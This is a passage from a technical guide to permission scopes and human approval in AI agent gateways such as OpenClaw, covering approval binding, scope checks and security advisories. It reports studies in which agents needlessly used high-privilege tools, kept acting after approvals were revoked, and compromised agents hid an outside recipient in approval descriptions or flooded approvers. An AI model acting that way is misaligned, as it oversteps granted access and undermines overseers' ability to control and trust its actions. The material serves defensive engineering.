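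AgentX puts the resource in the scope's name. A key with `agent:support` can send messages only to the support agent, while `agent:*` works for all agents. Either way, the agent's own settings must mark it as public. AgentX's example is a bridge that passes messages from the chat service Slack to a support agent. The bridge gets only `agent:support`, so it can't open the dashboard or the task history. OpenClaw's write scope couldn't be used this way because it always includes read.

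Other services let a key's role vary by team or project. LangWatch, which monitors AI applications, offers service keys that cover an entire organisation, certain teams or certain projects, with a role on each. One key could have a stronger role in a test project than in the live one.

OpenClaw restricts people to particular agents through their roles, not through scopes. An administrator can limit guests to one agent, but this limit applies only to people whose identity the gateway has verified, not to a script that connects with the shared token. A separate setting controls which conversations a person can read.

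### The price of finer scopes

In January 2026, OpenClaw's protocol listed five common scopes: read, write, admin, approvals and pairing. OpenClaw later added a sixth for voice secrets, and has since added two for sessions, one for questions and one for voice sessions. Each addition meets a need. For instance, the session scopes let a guest work with an agent without the right to call any tool on the gateway.

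Having more scopes makes it harder for people to predict what a key can do. A holder of `sessions.write` can archive their own conversations but can't delete them. They can publish ordinary code changes from their own sessions through the team's GitHub account, but not changes to the files that control the project's automated builds. These rules are sensible, but an administrator who wants to know what a guest can do has to learn dozens of them. Developers also have to choose among more scopes each time they add a method, and they could choose the wrong one.

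Narrow keys also fail more often. If a build fails overnight because its key lacks one permission, someone may well give it an admin key the next morning. Parkinson and colleagues observe that narrow grants shift the burden to users, who then face more approval requests. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of such requests.

*AgentBound* (2025) tested a program that drafts permission lists for MCP servers. Across 48 servers and 17 permissions, the program agreed with a human-written list on 787 of 816 decisions (96 percent), but only 28 of the 48 lists were completely correct. People will probably notice a missing permission when something breaks, but an unnecessary one can go undetected for years, so a person still has to read the list.

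For most gateways, it probably makes sense to start with a few scopes that the server enforces separately, add a per-agent limit, and split a scope only when an actual client needs only part of it.

### How much access goes unused

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) collected 447,238 workflows, the files that tell GitHub Actions what to run, from 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8 percent of the workflows were over-privileged.

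That number depends on how the study defined over-privilege and how it collected workflows. At the time, every workflow could write to its repository unless the developer restricted it, and only 900 workflows, or 0.2 percent, set permissions at all. Koishybayev and colleagues hold that build systems should hardly ever write to the code, so they counted the other 99.8 percent as over-privileged without checking which ones used the permission. Their collection method also favoured repositories whose workflows change the repository or call GitHub's interfaces, where some writing is to be expected. The study does establish that developers almost never change the default, and of the 900 workflows that set permissions, only 62 percent were read-only.

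*Granite*, a newer study by Moazen and colleagues, measures over-privileging more directly, using 12,915 jobs from popular repositories. A job is a series of steps that share one token, even though the steps often come from different outside developers. In one example, a job checks out the code, lists the changed files and posts comments on a proposed change. Only the last step needs write access, but the shared token gives it to all three. The study found that 46.3 percent of the jobs were over-privileged in this way. The two studies used different definitions and samples, so the drop from 99.8 percent doesn't show that developers have improved.

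The remedy keeps the real token away from the steps. Each step gets a substitute that only identifies it, and a separate controller adds the real token to requests that the step's own policy permits. In a test on 42 over-privileged jobs, this removed write access from about 83 percent of the steps that had held it. In performance tests, it slowed steps by an average of 7.9 percent. An agent whose tools all use one GitHub token has the same problem as these jobs, and a gateway could handle it the same way.

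For MCP servers the evidence is weaker. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network calls in 1,438 servers, system calls such as starting other programs in 1,237, file access in 613 and direct memory access in 25. The scan shows what the code can do, but not whether any of it is excessive, since a web search tool, for example, needs the network.

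Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers behave more dangerously, but their data suggest the opposite. They base this conclusion on a table in which servers with at most ten stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks) account for 1,837 calls. The table's totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they must be counts of servers rather than calls, and most servers have few stars. System calls appear in 45 percent of the servers with at most ten stars and in 91 percent of those with 1,001 to 10,000.

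*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use permissions they don't need, using 544 simulated tasks and eleven models. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. A model failed if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

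Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30 percent of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did worst at 64.9 percent, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10 percent. Faults made the results worse. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool first in 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The definition of failure is strict, and a person whose first two tools had failed might also try an administrator's tool. Still, network faults are routine, and an agent with broad permissions will apparently use those permissions more when faults occur.

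Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models the same tasks and told them how much privilege each tool carried. This lowered the rate of needless high-privilege choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models it mainly delayed them until the ordinary tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. Labels are easy to add and worth having, but a model that still completes only half its tasks without high-privilege tools needs a key that withholds the permission.

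### Smallest scopes for typical clients

The table uses the names of the four rights, with OpenClaw's narrower scopes where they fit better. If a gateway can't enforce the limit in the last column, a separate gateway or an agent with fewer tools can be used instead.

| Client | Smallest scopes | Limit to |
|---|---|---|
| Status dashboard on an office wall | Read | One project, with transcripts hidden |
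| Build system that asks for a report on failures | Execute | The build agent |
| Slack bridge for customers' questions | Execute, without read if possible | The support agent |
| Guest working in a browser | `sessions.write` | Their own conversations, in a sandbox |
| On-call approver's phone | Read and approve | The agents on that person's watch |
| Voice app | `talk` | One agent, since speaking to it is still execute |
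| Script that deploys new settings | Admin | A single deployment |
| Build agent calling GitHub (outbound) | Read code, write issues | One repository |

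## The right to approve

Scopes define in advance what a client may do, whereas approval is given or refused for a single action when an agent proposes it. Approval suits actions that are sometimes routine and sometimes disastrous, such as deleting a branch.

### From request to execution

Suppose the build agent runs its commands on a node, OpenClaw's term for a separate machine paired with the gateway. The agent decides an old branch is in the way and proposes `git push origin --delete release-2.4`. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes what happens next.

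1. The gateway compares the command with its rules. Some commands may run at once and some never may. This one needs a decision.
2. The gateway stores the command, its working directory, the agent and the session in an approval record, and holds the command.
3. It notifies the connected clients.
4. A client with the approvals scope answers "allow once", "allow always" or "deny".
5. If the answer is yes, the gateway sends the stored command to the node, which runs it. If the answer is no, the gateway discards it.

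If the gateway can't reach anyone who could answer, it denies the request by default. After a denial, OpenClaw stops the agent from reusing the output of an earlier run of the same command, which the agent might otherwise report as new.

None of this happens on a fresh installation of that version. Commands on the gateway's own machine and on nodes run without any prompt until the operator tightens the settings.

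### Why approve is separate from execute

A caller whose key can both request and approve actions can approve its own requests. Someone who steals that key needs one extra API call to get past the approval step.

*CVE-2026-28473* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a client with only the write scope use the chat command `/approve`. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway ran that command through an internal client with higher privileges and never checked for the approvals scope. GoClaw's operator role includes both write and approval rights by design.

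Accountants call the remedy separation of duties. The person who enters an invoice doesn't also authorise the payment, so fraud requires two people to collude and a mistake has to get past both. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include a version of it, illustrated by a safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

With agents, the approver must also be out of the agent's reach. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if someone who has compromised the agent can't produce the approval. It cites a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the stranger who had requested the reset. Keeping an approval key in a file that the agent can read is no safer, because anyone who compromises the agent can use the key.

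One person can still sensibly hold both the right to execute and the right to approve. When a developer runs a coding agent on their own laptop, the approval prompt is there to catch the agent's mistakes and injected instructions, not fraud by the developer. The same goes for someone who runs a gateway alone. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, the standard grant for its command-line tool includes both admin and approvals. Even then, it's worth putting the two rights on separate keys, with the execute key in the script and the approve key on the phone, so that a thief who copies the script's key can't approve anything.

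For payments and shared production systems, the requester and the approver should be different people. Checking scopes doesn't guarantee this, because two keys with different scopes may belong to the same person. The gateway has to compare the keys' owners, which is another reason to record an owner for each key.

### Binding an approval to one action

A sound approval specifies the exact action with its arguments, who requested it, when the approval expires and how often anyone may use it. Lecture slides from UT Austin warn that "approve deployment" is too vague. In their example, an agent wants to publish a make-up quiz, and the approver sees the student, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. A record for the build agent's request could look like this:

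```json
{
  "action": "run_command",
  "arguments": ["git", "push", "origin", "--delete", "release-2.4"],
  "machine": "build-01",
  "directory": "/work/shop",
  "requester": {"key": "ci-pipeline", "agent": "build", "session": "s-812"},
  "precondition": {"latest_commit": "9c1e4b7"},
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T14:15:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The same JSON can list its fields in any order, so the gateway puts the record into a standard form before hashing it. The approval applies to that hash. Before execution, the gateway hashes what it is about to run and compares the two hashes. It can also run its stored copy. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that does this and refuses if the agent resends the arguments with any change.

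An approval's expiry matters because the approver judged the situation as it was when they gave the approval. Without an expiry, a compromised agent could hold the approval and use it later, when the action would do more harm.

### When the action changes after approval

Two flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed in early 2026 show how much an approval has to cover. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* describes how a client could reuse an approved request with different environment variables, which can change what a program does. The fix ties the approval to the arguments, directory, agent, session and a hash of the environment. In OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp*, the approver saw only the inner part of a command, but the gateway ran all of it, including a wrapper program that an attacker might have supplied.

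Scripts are harder because the command `bash cleanup.sh` stays the same when somebody rewrites `cleanup.sh`. OpenClaw therefore also tries to record the file, and denies the run if the file has changed. If it can't identify exactly one file to record, it doesn't create the approval.

Many agent frameworks do less. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this kind of binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three resisted changes after approval, one resisted some of them and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, even if someone has replaced them since the approval.

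*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a general standard called consent integrity. A trusted component outside the agent must describe the real action, including the facts that matter for security. It must show the description over a channel that the agent can't alter or answer, and the approval must apply only to that action. Weng's prototype, which compares hashes, refused all three swapped actions in a test. This confirms that the code works, but the protection depends on the agent having no other way to run commands, which Weng assumes.

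A hash also can't detect a change in the outside world. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases where the approved call is unchanged but now has a different effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves payment of an invoice just before the company blocks the vendor. The old approval should no longer count. The precondition in the record above likewise requires the gateway to request approval again if a colleague adds a commit to `release-2.4` after the first approval.

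Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 approval flaws, all now fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the action, and in five it survived a change that should have ended it. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the action's effect permanent, so that nothing can change between the check and the write.

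The check must also confirm that the same approval is both live and for the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. A check that tests the two conditions separately finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), so it allows the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

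Agents can't be relied on to notice that an approval has been revoked. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models mostly continued the task if nobody told them about the revocation, even when they could have looked it up. In one set of coding tasks, the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, and it published all twelve releases whose approval had been revoked. When the service also checked the approval, it published none of them, and in eleven of the twelve cases the agent then published to a test site it was allowed to use. The approval check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

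### One approval, two payments

A single-use token doesn't guarantee that an approved action happens only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. A gateway that records only the used token issues a new one under the same confirmation, and the money goes out twice.

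The researchers tested how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times each, making 10,152 runs in total. The agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8 percent of runs. The rate was 58 percent after a lost reply, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result and 24 percent after a handover or restart. Every run had an uncertain outcome by design, so repeats must be much rarer in ordinary work. But timeouts happen every day, and trying again is often the right response.

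The solution is to count uses of the confirmation instead of uses of the token. Xu and colleagues do this in three stages.

1. Issue: the gateway looks for a record with this confirmation and this action. If there is one, it returns that record instead of creating another.
2. Prepare: in one indivisible database update, the gateway marks the use as taken and creates an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. If two requests arrive together, only one succeeds.
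3. Commit: the gateway calls the service with the idempotency key and marks the use as complete when it gets a receipt.

If the gateway crashes after the second stage, it retries with the same idempotency key, and the service returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. This prevented every duplicate in the tests and took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary table on the server worked just as well as a signed token, so most gateways could add this without a new token format. But if a bank's interface ignores idempotency keys, the gateway can't safely retry a payment after a crash, and somebody has to check whether the first one went through.

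### Approvals that grant rights

Some approvals grant lasting permissions, for example when an administrator pairs a new device with the gateway. If approvers could grant more permissions than they hold, the pairing scope would be equivalent to admin, because its holder could connect a second laptop, request admin for it and approve the request.

OpenClaw prevents this by requiring the approver to hold either admin or every scope the new device requests. If the first approver lacks admin, no device they approve can have it, nor can any device approved from that one. A paired device that later requests more scopes needs a new approval. The exception is a short-lived, single-use setup credential created on the gateway's own machine, which can make the owner's browser an administrator.

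Comparing scopes isn't enough for a node, because a node doesn't ask for the right to read or write on the gateway. It offers commands that the gateway can run on it. Approving a node adds to what agents can do, and therefore to the effective permissions of every client that can message those agents. OpenClaw sets the approver's required scopes according to the commands that the node declares:

| Declared commands | Scopes the approver needs |
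|---|---|
| None | Pairing |
| Ordinary commands | Pairing and write |
| Listing folders (`fs.listDir`), finding or running programs (`system.which` and the two `system.run` commands), relaying a browser (the two `browser.proxy` commands), or reading or changing the node's own approval rules (the two `system.execApprovals` commands) | Pairing and admin |

Even after an administrator approves the node, dangerous or privacy-sensitive commands need a separate entry in the gateway's settings, and the node's own rules for running commands still apply.

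"Allow always" grants a lasting right too. Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has limited such a grant to the same arguments in the same directory. A grant for a scheduled job lasts until someone revokes it, someone edits the job, or it reaches an expiry set by the approver or the operator. A cautious operator might limit the on-call phone to "allow once" and let only administrators grant standing permissions.

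### How carefully people review requests

The 93 percent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2026. The figure covers users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The 93 percent approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully those users read, because we don't know which requests they should have refused. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. The rate does show that the great majority of interruptions didn't change what the agent did.

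Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It puts the approval rate at 97 percent and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

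Anthropic published this while making an automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. But they had as little to lose at the start of a session as at the end, so that doesn't explain the decline. Fatigue is the most likely cause, unless the testers who saw the most prompts were less careful to begin with.

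Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or they may have more opinions about them. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

### Fewer and clearer requests

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists several coding agents that allow everything inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Requests can also be graded, as in the code editor Cursor, which lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require stronger proof of identity or deny it.

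Another model can review the routine requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic found that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In those it missed, it usually identified the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

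Parkinson and colleagues propose batching requests. The owner sets outer limits and a budget, within which the agent can get temporary extra permissions without asking. When the budget runs out, the owner receives one combined request. They haven't tested this yet. The owner could miss one bad request among twenty good ones, but separate requests can also mislead. Reading a customer file and posting a report may each be fine, but doing both leaks the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes prompts that show what the pending action would complete, given what the agent has already done.

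The wording of an approval request also matters, especially if the agent writes it. Kodathala and colleagues tested a case where a user asks for a report to be sent to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outsider. The agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email. When the gateway built the description from the actual call, all 15 refused. Across all the tests, gateway descriptions raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No human approvers were tested, so the effect on a tired developer is unknown.

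Describing shell commands is much harder than listing an email's recipients. Weng's prototype analysed 1,330 ways to abuse common programs and let 10 percent through without a prompt. It could name a specific danger in only 405 cases and marked another 792 as impossible to inspect. It also prompted for 95.9 percent of 28,798 examples of normal use, a higher rate than for the abusive commands, so an approver would learn very little from seeing a prompt. Trusting more programs would reduce the number of prompts, but every abuse that got through used a program already on the trusted list.

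An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by making the agent send many requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven mechanisms. None of them limited the number of requests, and in five, a single model turn produced 20. Their own gateway limits the request rate, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated denials, yet flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time against a simulated human approver.

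### A wider scope or proof of presence

Developers use the term "step-up" for two different requests that can look the same on a phone. If the build agent's key doesn't allow it to delete branches, somebody who holds that right has to grant it, which widens the agent's permissions during the task. If the key already allows deletion, the gateway may still require a fingerprint to confirm that the owner is present before such a drastic action.

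A fingerprint check protects against misuse of a stolen key or an unattended laptop. It adds no permissions, so a guest who provides a fingerprint can still do only what a guest is allowed to do. An admin scope doesn't show that anyone is at the keyboard.

Proof of presence doesn't identify the action either. An attacker who obtains a one-time code can use it to confirm a different action. European payment rules therefore require the code to be tied to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both. Kodathala and colleagues tie the approval to the action with a passkey, a private key that the owner's phone uses to sign after a fingerprint or PIN check. The gateway includes the action's hash in the data that the phone signs, so the signature confirms both the person and the action. However, the phone doesn't display that data, so the owner has to trust the web page that describes the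 action. In the researchers' experiments, a second device was no more effective than a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but only the second device would help if an attacker took over that machine.

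## Checking scopes on every request

A key's row lists its scopes, but the gateway must work out which of them apply when a request arrives. The key's owner may have changed jobs since the key was created, or the session may have a tighter limit. The scopes that apply are the key's effective scopes. Together with what the agents' tools can do, they make up the key's effective permissions.

### Stored scopes and claimed scopes

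The gateway must read the scopes from its own records, because a client can claim permissions it doesn't have. Tari's *API Keys for AI Agents*, a guide to a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can operate, describes the simplest version. The wallet software looks up the key's record on every call and enforces the permissions stored there, so an agent whose key covers only account balances can't get more access by claiming to be an administrator.

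A client may still declare scopes to receive fewer than it could have. A monitoring program might ask for read access only, so that a bug in it can't start an agent. The declaration is safe as long as it can only reduce the client's access.

OpenClaw's gateway has failed to check scopes properly more than once. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, describes a flaw in which the gateway accepted the scopes a client declared without verifying them. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) reports that callers who knew the shared secret could assign themselves admin before anyone had approved their device. A related flaw remained until version 2026.5.18. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53821* (2026), the gateway accepted declared scopes before comparing them with those the server had approved, so some restricted clients could obtain admin.

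### OpenClaw's four steps

OpenClaw combines up to four sets of scopes when a person connects. Suppose Maya, a maintainer, opens the browser dashboard on a meeting-room computer. The company's sign-in proxy verifies who she is and adds a header that caps the session at the read scope.

1. The gateway starts with the scopes that an administrator approved for the device. Nobody has paired this computer, so it contributes none, whatever it claims.
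2. It adds any scopes that the settings grant to Maya's verified identity. She has `operator.write`, the execute right.
3. It applies the session cap. Write includes read, so a write grant under a read cap leaves `operator.read`.
4. It applies the ceiling of her role. Maintainers may have read, write and approvals, so read remains.

Maya can watch the agents from the meeting room but can't send them a message.

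The third step works only if the gateway first expands each scope into everything it includes. A comparison of the bare strings `operator.write` and `operator.read` would find nothing in common and leave Maya with no access. If *E* stands for this expansion, the whole calculation is

*E*(device ∪ identity grant) ∩ *E*(session cap) ∩ *E*(role)

The gateway has to compute the union before the intersections. If it capped the device's scopes and then added the identity grant, Maya would have write access again. It can apply the cap and the role ceiling in either order.

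The header caps scopes only when it is present, and an empty header allows none. If a misconfigured proxy drops the header, Maya regains her write access. Operators who rely on such caps should test what happens when the header is missing.

### Demotion without new keys

misp-workbench applies the same rule to API keys. On each request, it intersects the key's scopes with the scopes that the owner's role has at that moment. Suppose an analyst with six keys moves to another team, and an administrator reduces her role to read-only. All six keys lose their write access on the next request, and nobody has to find them, replace them or update the programs that use them. If the server had copied her role into each key at creation, the keys would have kept her old rights.

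The same check blocks a key once someone disables or deletes its owner's account, for example after the owner leaves. If the analyst gets her old role back, the keys regain their old access, because their own lists of scopes never changed.

The drawback is that the key loses access silently, so a nightly import may start failing because of a personnel change its operator never heard about. The error message should explain that the owner's role no longer covers the request, and a key that a whole team depends on should belong to a service account.

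GoClaw derives a key's role from the key's scopes alone, so demoting the administrator who created a key apparently leaves that key unchanged.

To compute the intersection, the gateway also has to know whose role to look up. OpenClaw's reusable device tokens don't identify a person, so people could have used them to get around their role's ceiling. Once an operator configures roles, the gateway stops issuing these tokens to people who sign in with a verified identity. When an administrator changes someone's role, OpenClaw closes that person's open connections, and the new ceiling applies when they reconnect. Stopping work that the gateway has already accepted falls under revocation.

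### The same method can need different rights

GoClaw checks the caller's role against the name of the method. This is easy to audit, but one method can do both harmless and drastic things, depending on its arguments. Three cases from OpenClaw's list show this:

| Method | Execute is enough for | Admin is required for |
|---|---|---|
| `agent` | An ordinary message to an agent | The session commands `/new` and `/reset` |
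| `fs.listDir` | Listing folders on the gateway's own machine, within the agents' workspaces | Listing folders on a paired node |
| `sessions.delete` | Deleting archived conversations | Any other deletion |

A check by name would have to assign a single right to each row. Requiring admin for `agent` would mean giving every chat client an admin key, and requiring only execute would let them all run the session commands.

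OpenClaw works out the required scope from the request's arguments before it runs the method, so that every refusal has the same form. The arguments aren't always enough. For example, a request to approve a node contains only a reference to the pending record, and the required scopes depend on the commands listed in that record, so the code that handles the approval has to check the scopes itself.

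Splitting a method in two is usually cleaner where possible. A separate method for resetting sessions could have a fixed scope requirement, so the server wouldn't have to parse a chat message to determine it.

### Default denial and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper gives a principle for each of the two common ways that checks go missing. The first, default denial, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the system refuses anything that no rule allows.

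GoClaw's documented method table allows access by default for viewers, its lowest role. It lists the methods that need admin or operator and gives viewers "everything else". If a developer adds a method that exports an agent's configuration and forgets to list it, every read key can presumably call it. With default denial, the same mistake would produce an error on first use, so somebody would fix it quickly.

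OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's hand-written list of settings that agents must not change. As developers added settings, the list became outdated, and a manipulated agent with access to the owner's gateway tool could change sensitive settings missing from it. A list of settings that agents may change would also have become outdated, but the new settings would have stayed protected.

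Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. In an agent gateway, a client might be able to change the same setting through a direct method call, a typed chat command, a web request, a plugin or an agent's tool. The gateway has to check requests on all five routes, because an attacker can use any route that lacks the check.

Approvals have the same problem. OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API* describes a web route that runs a single tool without an agent and adds no approval prompt. To compensate, OpenClaw blocks 13 tools there by default, including the ones that run shell commands, write files and create scheduled jobs. Operators can change this list, but if one allows the shell, blocking the file-writing tools achieves very little, because a shell can write files too.

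### Routes that ignore scopes

Some routes ignore scopes by design. OpenClaw's *OpenAI chat completions* describes a route that imitates OpenAI's interface so that existing chat programs can connect to an agent. To connect Open WebUI, for example, the operator enters the gateway's address, its shared token and a model name. A caller with the shared token gets admin, approvals, pairing, read, write and access to voice secrets, whatever scopes it declares. The routes for direct tool calls and session histories follow the same rule. The chat route is off by default, but the tool route is always on.

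The default is probably broad for compatibility. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* calls the chat routes "compatibility endpoints", and a program written for OpenAI's interface wouldn't normally send OpenClaw's scopes. The shared token also doesn't identify a person, so the gateway has no role it can use to narrow the scopes.

The gateway also overrides a caller that requests fewer scopes. This isn't needed for compatibility, since programs that declare nothing would work either way. Honouring the request would limit the damage from a bug in a legitimate program, though it wouldn't stop a thief, who could leave the declaration out.

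GoClaw's exception for installations without a gateway token applies to the whole gateway. It is documented as a backward compatibility measure that lets self-hosted installations work without strict authentication. The exception also makes tests misleading, because a read-only key can do everything on a developer's laptop with no token configured. And if a faulty deployment loses the token setting on a live server, the gateway opens to everyone instead of refusing to start. A safer compromise would be to accept callers without keys only from the same machine.

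### One kind of flaw, at least 14 times

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway's connection interface. Seven of these were critical and 47 high in severity. Across all 470, the researchers found that the dominant pattern was developers placing separate checks in each layer and at each call instead of enforcing one shared policy.

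*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Access control failures were again among the most common weaknesses, although the study didn't test whether anyone could exploit them.

These numbers partly depend on how much attention each project received. OpenClaw got more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, and many researchers examined it, so a gateway with three advisories isn't necessarily safer than OpenClaw.

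In at least 14 of OpenClaw's 2026 advisories, a caller with narrower rights could reach an action reserved for callers with wider rights, because the check on one route to that action was missing from another. In eight of the 14, the caller had execute rights.

Messages were a common way around scope checks. OSV's *GHSA-3w6x-gv34-mqpf* (2026) and two entries in GitLab's public advisory database, *GHSA-5r8f-96gm-5j6g* (2026) and *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026), describe admin actions that a client without admin access could trigger through message or command handling. The direct method for such an action may have had the right check, but the message handler had its own code.

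In other cases, the gateway failed to preserve the caller's rights during an internal call. GitHub's *GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw* (2026) describes plugin routes that ran with admin rights regardless of the caller's rights. The fix kept the caller's limits, but OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) later reported that plugin routes could still widen read access to execute access. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25125* (2026) covers agent runs that gave a client with execute access the use of owner-only tools.

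Two interfaces can also apply different rules to the same data. In OSV's *CVE-2026-35619* (2026), a client with only the approvals scope could read a model list that required the read scope. According to OSV's *GHSA-68f8-9mhj-h2mp*, this happened because one interface checked scopes centrally before running any method, while the other checked only that the key was valid. In another case, OSV's *CVE-2026-42432* (2026), the gateway skipped a check when a paired node reconnected. An entry from GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes a check that the gateway failed to enforce for outside chat channels.

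The table lists 12 of the 14. The other two concern chat commands that changed settings. A dash means that no rating is listed.

| Caller had | Could reach | Severity | Fixed in | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Approve | – | 2026.2.2 | NVD |
| Execute | Owner-only tools | High (8.7) | 2026.3.1 | Positive Technologies |
| Pairing | Admin | Critical | 2026.3.11 | GitHub |
| Execute | Admin | High | 2026.3.22 | OSV |
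| Approve | Read | Medium (5.3) | 2026.3.24 | OSV |
| Access to plugin routes | Admin | – | 2026.3.25 | GitHub |
| Execute | Admin | – | 2026.3.28 | GitLab |
| Execute | Admin | Low or medium | 2026.3.28 | GitLab |
| An outside chat channel | Admin | – | 2026.3.28 | GCVE |
| Read | Execute | Low (2.0) | 2026.4.8 | OSV |
| A paired node | Commands that need admin | High (7.3) | 2026.4.8 | OSV |
| Execute | Approve and admin | High (8.8) | 2026.5.18 | GitLab |

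The severity ratings are uncertain. OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026) gives the entry marked "low or medium" a score of 2.3, which is low, but also lists the maintainers' own rating of medium. OSV scores the self-assigned admin scopes described earlier at 5.3, while VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Unpaired Device Identity in Shared Gateway Authentication* gives 8.7 to what appears to be the same flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.25. These two scores differ mainly in the assumed damage, which is slight in the first and high in the second. Someone who already considers every holder of the shared secret a trusted operator will see little harm in one of them gaining admin.

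### Check where the effect happens

The most reliable place for a check is the function that produces the effect, because every route has to pass through it. In outline:

```python
def change_setting(caller, name, value):
    require(caller, "admin")          # every route ends here
    settings[name] = value

def handle_chat(caller, text):
    require(caller, "write")
    command = parse(text)
    if command.kind == "set":
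        change_setting(caller, command.name, command.value)
```

The last line passes on the original caller's identity. If it passed the gateway's identity instead, the admin check would always succeed. The flaw that let an execute key approve actions worked this way.

An early check is still useful because it can refuse a request before the gateway has done much of the work. But if somebody later adds a sixth route, the check that protects the setting is the one made at the point where the setting is changed.

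Tests should check every scope against every effect, through every route, including chat commands and agents' tools. GoClaw's five scopes and roughly 308 web endpoints make about 1,540 combinations, which a computer can test in minutes. Developers normally notice when a permitted action fails, so the most valuable tests check that forbidden actions are refused. The fix in OSV's entry on internal commands came with both kinds of test, one confirming that an administrator succeeds and another that everyone else is refused.

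The tests' expected results have to come from a person's decision about who should have access. If developers generate them from the current code, the tests will preserve the code's mistakes. Suwansathit and colleagues found an example in OpenClaw's Telegram connection. A test confirmed that the gateway admitted people by username, even though a stranger can claim a username its owner has given up. The test passed until the developers recognised the feature as a vulnerability and reversed the expected result.

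### Separate gateways for hostile parties

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one operator or one mutually trusting team per gateway. Scopes aren't meant to protect hostile users from each other, and the document describes roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". People who might attack each other should have separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

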